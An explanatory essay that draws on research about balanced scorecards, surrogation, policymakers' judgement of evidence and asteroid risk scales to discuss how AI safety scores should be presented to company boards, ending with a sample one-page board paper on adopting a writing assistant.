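Management accountants have long studied summary reports. A *balanced scorecard* lists a business unit's results under four headings: finance, customers, internal processes, and learning and growth. Each unit is supposed to choose measures that suit its own strategy, so two units' scorecards share some measures but not others. The scorecard doesn't combine the results, so readers have to do that themselves.

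Lipe and Salterio's *The Balanced Scorecard* (2000) tested how well readers use a set of measures to judge performance. According to a summary by Taylor (2004), 58 MBA students received the scorecards of two divisions of a clothing company, along with each division's strategy and its target for every measure. Some measures were common to both divisions and others were unique to one, and the study varied which division did better on each type. The students rated a division more highly when it did well on the common measures. Good results on its unique measures had no similar effect, which suggests that the students largely ignored the measures each division had chosen to reflect its own strategy.

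This is probably because common measures are easier to compare. In the summary, Taylor sometimes calls the participants managers, but they were students, and actual managers of such divisions might better understand what the unique measures mean.

If AI buyers behave the same way, they will neglect risks that only one product has. Suppose a company is choosing between a chatbot and an agent that can edit files. Both have a published refusal rate, but only the agent has been tested for deleting files without permission. A buyer like Lipe and Salterio's students would compare the refusal rates and give the deletion test little weight. A composite score could correct this, because a formula counts every indicator it includes. But public indices mostly apply the same indicators to every company or model, so the score would probably leave out the deletion test.

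Later experiments found that the effect depends on what evaluators know. Banker, Chang and Pizzini, in *The Balanced Scorecard*, confirmed that evaluators rely more on common measures than on unique ones. But when evaluators also received detailed information on how the measures related to the unit's strategy, they relied more on the strategically important measures than on the common ones. Gagne, Hollister and Tully, in *Using the Balanced Scorecard*, found that evaluators used both common and unique measures, so evaluators don't always neglect the unique ones.

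In *The judgmental effects of management communications and a fifth balanced scorecard category*, Kaplan and Wisner found that when a company adopted an unusual goal but top management said little about it, evaluators gave less weight to differences in managers' performance on that goal. AI safety would be an unusual goal in most companies, so managers will probably discount a safety score if an executive adds it to the quarterly report without explaining why it matters.

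### When the measure replaces the goal

Managers can also make the mistake of treating a measure as if it were the thing it was meant to measure, which is called *surrogation*. For example, suppose a shop manager wants loyal customers and uses a satisfaction survey to track loyalty. She is surrogating if she spends her budget on raising the survey score when she could have done more for loyalty some other way.

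*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments in which managers were more likely to surrogate, or treat a measure as if it were the goal itself, when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal than when it depended on several. *Surrogation*, a later study of measurement and mental effort, reports that the presence of a measure was enough to cause this, even without pay tied to it, and suggests that people surrogate partly because it takes less effort.

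A bonus for using only AI suppliers graded B or better would tie pay to one measure, even if that grade combined 37 indicators. The experiments compared one measure with several, so they don't show whether a composite is more like one measure or several. A composite may be harder to game than a single indicator, because raising one indicator changes the total only a little. But the executive still sees one grade, and she has no reason to look into a supplier's weaknesses once it has a B.

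Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that managers surrogated less when they had chosen the strategy themselves. To the researchers' surprise, deliberating about the strategy did not reduce surrogation. If that carries over to AI, directors should decide what they want from an AI system before they pick a score to track it. Merely discussing a score that someone else has chosen may not prevent surrogation.

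### Officials judging the size of a result

Officials who decide which public programmes to fund, like executives reading safety scores, have to turn several facts into one judgement of value. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested 191 US federal employees, mostly in senior grades, whose work involved evidence about programmes. About 13% of those invited took part.

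Each official saw six hypothetical programmes and gave the highest cost at which each would be worth funding. The descriptions stated how many people the programme reached, what it achieved and how long the effects lasted. Toma and Bell combined these facts into one measure:

Impact = people reached × increase in the share who benefit × years the benefit lasts

Some programmes affected only an intermediate step, such as clicking on an advertisement for a health group. For those, the researchers also multiplied by the chance that the step led to the final outcome. If a programme reached a million people and persuaded an extra 10% of them to click, and one in 100 of those joined the group for a year, its impact was 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 = 1,000 person-years.

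The officials' valuations rose much more slowly than impact, with an *elasticity* of 0.33, meaning that value was proportional to impact raised to the power 0.33. Officials would pay only about 26% more for twice the impact, and about ten times as much for 1,000 times the impact. Toma and Bell give 33% for a doubling, but that approximation works only for small changes.

Toma and Bell then tried two aids. One showed a high-impact and a lower-impact version of the same programme side by side. The other, an "impact calculator", converted each possible cost into an annual cost per person helped. They ran the same tests with 500 members of the American public, who also tried both aids together. The table shows the elasticities and the resulting estimates of how much more people would pay for 1,000 times the impact.

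| How people saw the programmes | Officials: elasticity | Officials: extra value | Public: elasticity | Public: extra value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.33 | 10 times | 0.21 | 4 times |
| With the impact calculator | 0.53 | 38 times | 0.38 | 14 times |
| Side by side | 0.59 | 60 times | 0.46 | 25 times |
| Both aids | Not tested | Not tested | 0.60 | 65 times |

The calculator is the best evidence here that a composite can help officials, because it only combined facts that were already on the page. Multiplying those facts gave the number of years of benefit, a real quantity, and nobody had to choose weights. An AI safety index that averages whistleblowing policies with jailbreak tests has no comparable unit, so the result supports calculated measures like "expected harmful answers per month" much more than it supports letter grades.

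Low elasticity isn't necessarily a mistake, because an official may value launching a programme whatever its size. Toma and Bell accept that preferences explain part of the result, but argue that they can't explain all of it, because a different layout of the same facts changed the answers. That seems right, although showing officials a cost per person also suggests what they ought to care about, and some may have answered accordingly.

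Officials' grade and general experience with evidence had no statistically significant link to how strongly they responded to impact. Those who saw programmes from their own policy area had an elasticity about 0.19 higher, but Toma and Bell mostly recruited them in a different way from the others, which could explain some of the difference. Officials as a group did better than the public, though that difference could have been due to chance. The most responsive quarter of officials raised their valuations almost in proportion to impact, while the least responsive quarter valued the best and worst programmes about equally. Using an aid didn't improve the judgements that officials later made without it, so a board that gets a clear comparison for one decision will probably need another for the next.

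### How the evidence was gathered

*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports that officials pay close attention to the size of an effect and very little to how credible the evidence for it is. The researchers surveyed 1,713 local government employees in the United States. Most were lower-level managers or frontline staff, and about 15% were elected officials, city managers or department heads. Each respondent saw tables comparing two hypothetical programmes on 15 randomly varied features and said which, if either, they would recommend.

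| Change in the programme's description | Increase in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 percentage points |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | 8.9 points |
| Low cost instead of high | 5.7 points |
| Statistically significant instead of not | 4.2 points |
| 5,000 people studied instead of 20 | 3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | 2.2 points (not statistically significant) |

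Officials gave a large effect as much weight when it came from a focus group as when it came from a randomised experiment, even though a focus group can't show that a programme cut evictions. A "halo effect" may be one reason. Officials rated the evidence for a programme as 0.33 standard deviations more trustworthy when the programme had a large effect, even though the method was the same.

This can be reconciled with Toma and Bell, whose officials seemed to care too little about size, because the two studies asked different questions. Spohn and colleagues asked which of two programmes was better, while Toma and Bell asked how much each was worth. People can quickly see which of two results is larger and still judge poorly what the difference is worth. In Toma and Bell's side-by-side test, officials also spotted the best version easily but distinguished much less well between the weaker ones.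 AI scores present the same difficulty, since any reader can see that a B beats a C without knowing how much to pay for the difference.

The wording of results mattered too. Officials were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect if the table gave the effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points. For example, a fall in evictions from 6% to 4% can be reported as a fall of 33% or of two percentage points. An AI company that reduced successful jailbreaks by the same amount could accurately describe the change either way.

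Managers and frontline staff gave much the same answers, though the survey was too small to detect modest differences between roles. People with more research experience paid somewhat more attention to methods, but almost none of those differences remained significant after Spohn and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Only 0.7% of the people they contacted took part, so the sample may not represent officials in general. People who volunteer for a survey about evidence probably care more than their colleagues about how researchers gathered it.

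If directors also show a halo effect, a high AI safety score will make the tests behind it look better than they are. Directors would then be least inclined to ask staff for the detail when the score is reassuring, which is when a hidden weakness could do the most damage. This would weaken the common defence of summaries that directors can always ask for the detail.

### Figures that politicians don't want to see

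Responsibility could make people read more carefully, but it can also give them a position to defend. Danish city councillors, who run schools and elder care, have taken part in several experiments on this. In late 2014, 954 of the country's 2,445 councillors answered questions about how two suppliers of a public service had performed. In one experiment, they saw the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at each of two schools. They had to work out the satisfaction rates themselves, which were 84% and 75%.

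When the suppliers were labelled A and B, about three-quarters of councillors picked the better one. When they were labelled "public" and "private", councillors' answers depended on their political views. Among those with the strongest views on private provision, an estimated 84% to 98% answered correctly when the figures supported their views, but only 38% to 61% did when the figures contradicted them. Members of the Danish public showed a similar bias.

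In another experiment, councillors saw results for one, three or five kinds of medical rehabilitation, all showing that the same supplier was better. More evidence did not narrow the gap in correct answers between councillors who liked the answer and those who disliked it. When the private supplier was better, the gap grew from 28 to 50 percentage points as the evidence increased, mainly because those who liked the answer got it right more often. The gap grew by about as much when the public supplier was better, but that increase wasn't statistically significant.

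Asking councillors to justify their answers made the bias worse. When they knew they would have to defend their choice to someone who disagreed, the gap grew from 35 to 54 points. For the public it shrank from 51 to 34, though the evidence for that change is weaker. In a separate test, councillors asked for a justification spent about a fifth longer on the figures, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the bias. The increase came from councillors who had held office for five years or more, and newly elected ones showed no such effect. The experienced councillors may have learned to respond to a request for reasons by trying to win the argument.

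When safety results arrive, an executive who has championed an AI supplier or staked her reputation on a product launch is in a similar position to a politician, although she usually has no voters who would punish her for changing her mind. Making her accountable to the board could lead her to prepare a better defence of the supplier instead of assessing the evidence more fairly.

These experiments also support the use of summaries. The councillors had to calculate the satisfaction rates, which left room for mistakes that suited them. A printed "84% against 75%" would have left less room. Fixed weights have a similar advantage. In other research, left-leaning politicians usually treated pupils' well-being as more important than academic results, but they reversed that order when public schools had the better academic results. An executive with six domain scores could likewise decide that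 her favourite supplier's best domain is the one that matters. This would be harder with a composite whose weights the board agreed in advance.

### The case for trusting experienced judgement

Some psychologists think simple summaries suit experienced people particularly well. In fuzzy-trace theory, which Valerie Reyna helped develop, people take in both the exact details of information (*verbatim*) and its bottom-line meaning (*gist*). Reyna argues in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* (2018) that people rely more on gist as they gain experience in a field. This makes them more prone to certain biases, but she links it to healthier and more adaptive outcomes overall.

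*Physician Decision Making and Cardiac Risk* compared how students and physicians judged nine hypothetical patients at three levels of heart risk. Those with more knowledge were better at telling the levels apart, used fewer pieces of information, and made sharper all-or-nothing distinctions. A director who ignores most of the 37 indicators may similarly be drawing on expertise.

In the same research, the more knowledgeable doctors made much the same errors as the others when they estimated the probability that at least one of several things was true. *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* describes a study in which intelligence agents, college students and other adults made 30 choices between risky options, described as either gains or losses. The agents changed their answers with the description more than the students did, and were more confident in them. More generally, Helm,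 McCormick and Reyna write in *Expert Decision making* that experts often make better decisions in their own field than lay people do, but remain open to many of the same biases.

Managers could judge the same AI safety score differently depending on how it is worded. "Refuses 92% of harmful requests" and "answers 8% of harmful requests" describe one result, but even a director with business experience may find the first more acceptable.

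The bigger difficulty is that a composite score isn't a gist in Reyna's sense. A figure such as 2.66 is an exact detail, and a C+ is hardly more informative until someone explains what it means for the decision. A useful gist would be "this model is fine for drafting letters but shouldn't be allowed to change customers' accounts". The cardiologists could form a gist themselves because they knew what the symptoms meant. Most directors know finance or operations far better than AI testing, so someone else has to supply the gist.

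In *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*, Broniatowski (2019) recommends that intelligence analysts briefing policymakers on complex findings give them the essential bottom line alongside the precise details. An AI safety report written this way would open with a sentence about the decision, with the test results beside it, and might not need an overall grade.

### What would have to be true in a boardroom

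Little is known about how boards receive information about AI risk. In *AI-Proofing The Board and The C-suite*, an MIT research proposal, Pearlson (2025) treats this as an open question and asks how executives deal with AI risk today and how to create a scorecard that they and their boards could act on. The proposal was seeking funding and contains no results.

*The 3 Categories of AI Risk*, from NC State's ERM Initiative, summarises a global survey of executives' concerns for 2026. They ranked AI's data needs and exposure to cyberattack as the top AI-related risk. They were also concerned about fitting AI into existing systems and about finding or training staff. Both depend on the company that uses the AI rather than on its supplier, so a public index of AI developers can't measure them. A board that receives only such an index will learn little about some of its main concerns.

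Directors can reason well from a summary and ask staff for the rest only if someone who understands both the tests and the business translates the score into a statement about the company's own use of AI. Staff also need the underlying results, because with only the supplier's letter grade they can't answer a question about jailbreaks any better than the directors can. The person answering shouldn't have a bonus or project that depends on the grade, given how pay affected managers in the surrogation experiments and how Danish councillors defended their positions.

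Directors also need a reason to ask questions when the results are good. A board could require the same few details every time, such as the worst result and what the tests left out, instead of waiting for someone to become suspicious. Toma and Bell found that officials didn't carry the benefit of an aid over to later decisions, which is another reason to make this routine. None of these arrangements has been tested with boards and AI safety scores, so the case for them is inferred from studies of students, managers and officials doing other tasks.

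Timing may be the hardest condition to meet. Pearlson notes that boards review risks quarterly while AI development moves in weekly cycles. If directors ask about a score at one meeting and get the answer at the next, the company may be using a different model by then.

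## Ways to present scores that keep the detail available

The first page a board sees matters a great deal if the board has to wait a quarter for an answer. Publishers have options besides a single grade or a 120-page report. They can add a few facts to the grade, link it to the evidence or replace it with a recommendation. Each option restores something the composite lost but takes up some of the reader's time, and few have been tested on readers.

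### Domain scores in a table

The simplest addition is a score for each domain in the composite, so that readers can see low results that higher ones offset in the average. On EuroSafeAI's dashboard, xAI and Z.ai both have a C+ overall, with scores 0.3 points apart. In the domain scores that Emmerson and colleagues publish, xAI leads Z.ai by 10 points on cyber offence and trails it by nearly 7 on harmful manipulation. A buyer who cares about one of these domains can easily choose between the two using the domain scores, but not using the overall grade.

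Readers have more to take in when they compare more companies. This dashboard gives each company five grades, each with a number beside it. Comparing all nine companies means reading 45 grades, but a board choosing between two suppliers needs only ten.

The best evidence that a small table helps comes from medicine. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, tested "fact boxes", short tables of a treatment's benefits and harms. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 2,305 UK residents, matched to the census. Participants read about antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccination for older adults, either in a fact box or in text with the same facts. Participants answered 12 questions with the information still in view.

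| Outcome | Fact box | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, information in view | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| Correct answers from memory, about six weeks later | 29.8% | 27.7% |
| Correct answers six weeks later, information in view again | 77.5% | 65.4% |
| Would recommend the treatment to a relative (first survey) | 63.4% | 61.3% |
| Felt informed (1 to 7) | 5.51 | 5.43 |

The table improved comprehension by 0.39 standard deviations, or a little over one more correct answer out of 12, and helped people at every level of education and numeracy. Its effect on memory was much smaller (0.12 standard deviations). After six weeks, people in both groups correctly answered an average of about 0.1 of the four questions that asked for exact numbers. Directors will probably remember little of a scorecard they read weeks earlier, so they need it in front of them when they decide.

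Fact boxes made no significant difference to recommendations, trust or how informed people felt. Brick and colleagues chose treatments with no clearly best option, so unchanged recommendations aren't evidence against the format. But people who read the text felt almost as well informed as those who saw fact boxes, even though they got more answers wrong. This is another reason not to judge a scorecard by asking readers whether they understood it. Because the trial compared two layouts of the same facts, it can't show whether domain scores work better than a headline score alone.

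### Minimum requirements

A buyer can also set a minimum for each result that matters and reject any system that falls below it, whatever its average. This exposes a serious weakness while keeping the rest of the evidence, which would be lost if the lowest result became the whole score. The reader sees one extra line, such as "Jailbreak resistance: 48, minimum 60, not met". The minimum has to apply to the indicator rather than to its domain. The hypothetical Northway would pass a minimum of 60 for each domain, because its behaviour score is 70.

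A buyer could require at least a C in all four of EuroSafeAI's risk categories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai would pass, but xAI would fail because of its C- for manipulation, even though it ranks just above Z.ai overall. If the buyer instead required at least a C in each of the Future of Life Institute's six domains, all nine companies would fail, because none scores above a D+ for existential safety. A buyer that sets a minimum therefore has to decide what to do if no supplier meets it.

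Minimums also make measurement errors matter more. If a system deserves to pass six tests, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it, the system will fail at least one about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.95⁶), assuming the errors are independent. Setting a few minimums on results directly relevant to the intended use is safer than setting many.

Domin and Klawitter's experiment is the closest test with managers, but its limit applied to a single overall score, not to separate results.

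### Ranges around the grade

A range can show how much a grade depends on chance or on the builder's choices. A new label for AI models shows why readers need such a range. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. An AI judge checked whether each model showed helpful behaviour, such as encouraging users to reason for themselves, or avoided harmful behaviour, such as excessive flattery.

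The public website summarises the results in an "AI Nutrition Label", with an overall grade and separate grades for avoiding harm and promoting benefits. In the published example, GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B- (0.71) and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+ (0.69). These numbers match the share of all conversations that each model passed, so a benchmark with more metrics counts for more. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also report pass rates with every benchmark weighted equally. Luna then scores 72.3% for helpful behaviour and 58.5% for avoiding harm, and Sonnet scores 71.5% and 59.3%. Each model's two scores average 65.4%, so the models tie overall when benchmarks have equal weight.

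Differences between scores can also be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Terra beats Luna by 0.2 percentage points on helpful behaviour, with a 95% interval from −1.3 to 1.7, so the test can't show which is better. On avoiding harm, Terra leads by 2.1 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.8. These intervals cover only the choice of metrics, not how much the results would vary if the researchers reran the conversations or used another judge.

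The example label shows two decimals and no range. A line such as "B-, or level with Sonnet if every benchmark counts equally" would take a few seconds to read. For a single company, the publisher could give the grades produced by two or three reasonable sets of weights, as with Anthropic's C to B- in the Future of Life Institute's index. Without an explanation, though, a reader could think "C to B-" reflects chance rather than the choice of weights. Printed ranges help people interpret probability words, but it is still unknown whether they help with AI grades.

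### What was not measured

A score can be presented with one or two sentences about what it omits. This addresses the weakest result in EuroSafeAI's survey, which was readers' understanding of what the score doesn't represent. Choosing which omissions to mention is hard because every test leaves out almost everything.

The nutrition label would benefit from such a statement. Its top line is "Overall Impact", but Archiwaranguprok and colleagues explain that they measured behaviour in simulated conversations, not effects on people. A model that encourages a simulated student to think for herself may not make real students more independent. The label could add: "Tested in simulated conversations of up to six turns. Effects on real users were not measured."

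Readers can't be relied on to notice what is missing. In the fact-box trial, the survey company accidentally left out the sources of the medical evidence. Of the 1,519 participants who wrote a comment, only 3.2% mentioned the omission, though others may have noticed it. More (7.9%) commented on sample size, many because they thought "out of 100 children" meant that the researchers had studied only 100. One sentence about the size of the studies could have prevented that mistake. These findings suggest that a statement of omissions should include the source, the amount of evidence and any gap that could change the decision, but they don't test such a statement.

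### Weights chosen by the reader

Interactive scores let readers replace the builder's judgements with their own. On EuroSafeAI's dashboard, users can switch between companies and individual models, switch between average and worst-case results, and move the capability slider. The slider doesn't change the balance between the four risk categories, so a buyer who cares mainly about cyberattacks has to read that category's row separately.

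These controls require more attention from the reader than any other design here, because a slider is useful only to someone who already knows what she wants. In the survey, 15 of 21 volunteers agreed that the dashboard encouraged them to try other settings, and 14 highly rated the statement about understanding the weights. Emmerson and colleagues published no record of which controls the volunteers used or whether their choices improved.

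An executive can also change adjustable weights until her favourite supplier comes first, so a board should agree on its weights before it sees the companies' names.

### A recommended action in place of a score

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published stakeholder-specific vulnerability categorisation (SSVC) in 2019 as an alternative to ranking software security flaws by their CVSS severity. SSVC uses a decision tree that ends in an action instead of a score, and different kinds of organisation use different trees.

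In the version from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, an analyst answers four questions:

- Are attackers already exploiting the flaw, or is there at least a public demonstration of how to do it?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Does it give them partial or total control of the affected software?
- How much do the organisation's work and the public's well-being depend on the affected system?

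The answers lead to one of four actions. "Track" means fixing the flaw in a routine update, and "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing it sooner than usual, and "Act" means involving senior leaders and fixing it as soon as possible. If attackers are exploiting a flaw that gives them total control, but they can't automate the attack, the action is Track if the system matters little, Attend if it matters moderately and Act if it matters a great deal. The flaw is equally severe in all three cases, so its severity score isn't enough to choose the action.

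An executive can read the result in seconds and check the four answers behind it in a minute. The people who design the tree do most of the work, because they have to build every trade-off into its branches. The tree has 36 combinations of answers and only four outcomes, so it can't rank two flaws that both need action. A company could build a similar tree for AI systems by asking whether a working jailbreak is public, whether the system can act without approval, and how much harm a wrong action could do. The outcomes might be "release", "release with monitoring" and "hold".

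*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* compared only the outputs of SSVC and the other systems, so it can't show whether managers decide better when given a recommended action than when given a score.

### One asteroid, two scales

Astronomers use separate scales for the public and for specialists. The Torino scale, for the public, runs from 0 to 10 and has five colours. NASA defines each level by combining the chance of a collision with the damage it could do, and specifies who should pay attention. At level 1 there is "no cause for public attention or public concern". At level 3, officials and the public should take notice if the encounter is less than ten years away, but new observations will most likely bring the rating back to 0. *Impact risk scale revised* (Adler, 2005) reports that astronomers modified the scale after five years of controversial warnings, hoping to inform people without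 alarming them.

The Palermo scale is for specialists. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, proposed it for comparing the growing number of possible impacts. Its formula is

PS = log₁₀(P ÷ (f × T))

P is the chance that the asteroid will hit, T is the number of years until the possible impact, and f is the yearly chance of any asteroid impact with at least as much energy. Specialists estimate f as 0.03 × E^(−0.8), where E is the impact energy in megatons of TNT. A value of 0 means that the asteroid poses as great a risk as all others of its size or larger over the same period. *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale* recommends careful monitoring for values between −2 and 0 and some concern above 0.

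Asteroid 2024 YR4 tested both scales. A telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024, and astronomers soon found a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The table combines *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), which reviewed the response for NASA, with NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). The Palermo values are calculated from the formula, assuming an 8-megaton impact, which is plausible for an asteroid about 60 metres wide.

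| Date | Chance of hitting Earth | Torino level | Palermo value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% | 0 or 1 | −2.0 |
| 28 January 2025 | 1.2% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 | −0.2 |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 3 | −0.5 |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1 | −1.2 |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 0 | −3.1 |

The Torino scale has the same problem with boundaries as letter grades. Three teams calculated almost the same chance of impact in December, but two of them put the asteroid at level 1 and NASA's put it at 0. The rating then jumped from 1 to 3 when the chance passed 1%, and stayed there while the chance more than doubled and then halved. A 90% chance of local destruction would also be a 3. The Palermo scale shows these changes in the chance of impact. It also shows that even at its peak, the risk from the asteroid was slightly smaller than the combined risk from all other asteroids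 of its size or larger over the same eight years.

Along with the level, the public received the percentage chance of impact, which NASA published and updated as observations came in. NASA's posts on X each had hundreds of thousands of views. The European Space Agency advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact also means a 99% chance of no impact. NASA chose not to publish a map of where the asteroid might land, because a map would leave out the far larger region of space where it could pass safely. Somebody else published one, and a newspaper redrew it to include several countries that weren't on the original.

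Journalists often asked why the chance of impact kept changing. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that the chance often rises before it falls to zero. If the asteroid's possible positions on the day of the potential impact are spread evenly along a line of 1.3 million kilometres, Earth, which is about 13,000 kilometres wide, covers 1% of the line. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%, although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. Once the line no longer includes Earth, the chance is practically zero.

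An AI company's safety grade may fall because its models became less safe or because testers tested them more thoroughly, and a director would respond differently to each. A publisher who changes a grade should say which of these caused the change.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 also shows the value of naming what a scale leaves out. When NASA announced that the asteroid's Torino level had returned to 0, it also gave a 1.7% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon, which the scale doesn't cover. That chance later rose to 4.3%, until *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) ruled out the impact using the Webb space telescope.

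Borzych calls the episode generally a public relations success because the information was open and accurate and most of the press reported it soberly. That judgement is about what people were told, and it is much less clear what they understood. *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes* observes that critics of the Torino scale have mostly discussed its technical weaknesses. Wier and McAleavy (2026), in *Preparedness Stakeholder Perception of Near-Earth Object Risk*, still find little research on how the public and officials perceive asteroid risk, and plan to start interviewing emergency managers in 2027.

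### Whether readers open the detail

EuroSafeAI and ImpactBench both present a simple summary first, then the evidence for it. Readers can expand a risk category on EuroSafeAI's dashboard to see its benchmarks, each with a link to the original source. ImpactBench's website has a summary label, a page for comparing models by subject, and a page with individual metrics and test scenarios. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues expect people to start with the label and move to the detail as their questions become more specific.

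It is reasonable to expect readers to follow links to the detail, but the EuroSafeAI and ImpactBench teams don't report how often readers do. Fifteen of EuroSafeAI's 21 volunteers said they could find the sources, methods and limitations, which shows at most that the links are easy to find. ImpactBench's checks cover the quality of the test, including whether experts agree with the AI judge (they did in 83.3% of the cases reviewed). A website could record how many visitors go past the first page. A better study would give managers a decision in which the headline score and the detail support different choices, then put the detail on the first page for half of them and behind a link for the rest.

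Until somebody runs that study, it is safer to assume that busy readers won't open the linked detail. The first page should include anything that could reverse the decision, and staff who have to check the detail can use the links.

### A one-page example for a board

In this example, a company that runs an online forum wants to let users draft public posts with Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. The board paper uses the grades for Google in Emmerson and colleagues' overview, which appear to be worst-case scores. The grades combine Gemini 3.6 Flash with Gemma 4 31B, and the overall score is the plain average of the four categories.

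Google's weakest category is harmful manipulation, which also has the least reliable evidence. In the human check of rewritten prompts, 8 of the 24 manipulation prompts failed, all paraphrases or changes of tone, while the 8 work scenarios passed. The two AI judges also agreed with people less on manipulation (kappas of 0.66 and 0.71) than two people agreed with each other (0.79).

The board's minimum and the recommendation are invented. The page starts with the decision and puts the recommendation before the grade, so a director who reads only two lines still gets the main point.

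| | **Writing assistant for the forum** |
|---|---|
| **Decision today** | Should users be able to draft public posts with Gemini 3.6 Flash from next month? |
| **Recommendation** | Not yet. Allow a trial with 500 users, with a moderator checking posts before they appear. |
| **Headline** | C (50.9 out of 100) for Google's models on systemic risk. |
| **Weakest area** | Harmful manipulation: D+ (37.4). This includes requests to write propaganda, which is the most likely misuse on a forum. Our minimum here is a C, so the model doesn't meet it. |
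| **Other areas** | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: B- (60.9). Loss of control: C (52.9). Cyber offence: C (52.3). |
| **How certain this is** | These grades count the worst answer to each request. Counting the average answer would give about a B overall. The headline would be a C- if manipulation made up half the score and a C+ if we left it out. The D+ may be too harsh, because a third of the rewritten manipulation prompts that a checker examined no longer tested the original harm. |
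| **Not measured** | Our own filters, how often the model refuses harmless posts, and Google's newer Gemini 4 models. The grades combine two models, and we would use only one. |
| **What would change the recommendation** | Staff will test Gemini 3.6 Flash alone on 200 propaganda requests in our own setup. They will report the worst results as well as the average before the board decides on a full launch. |
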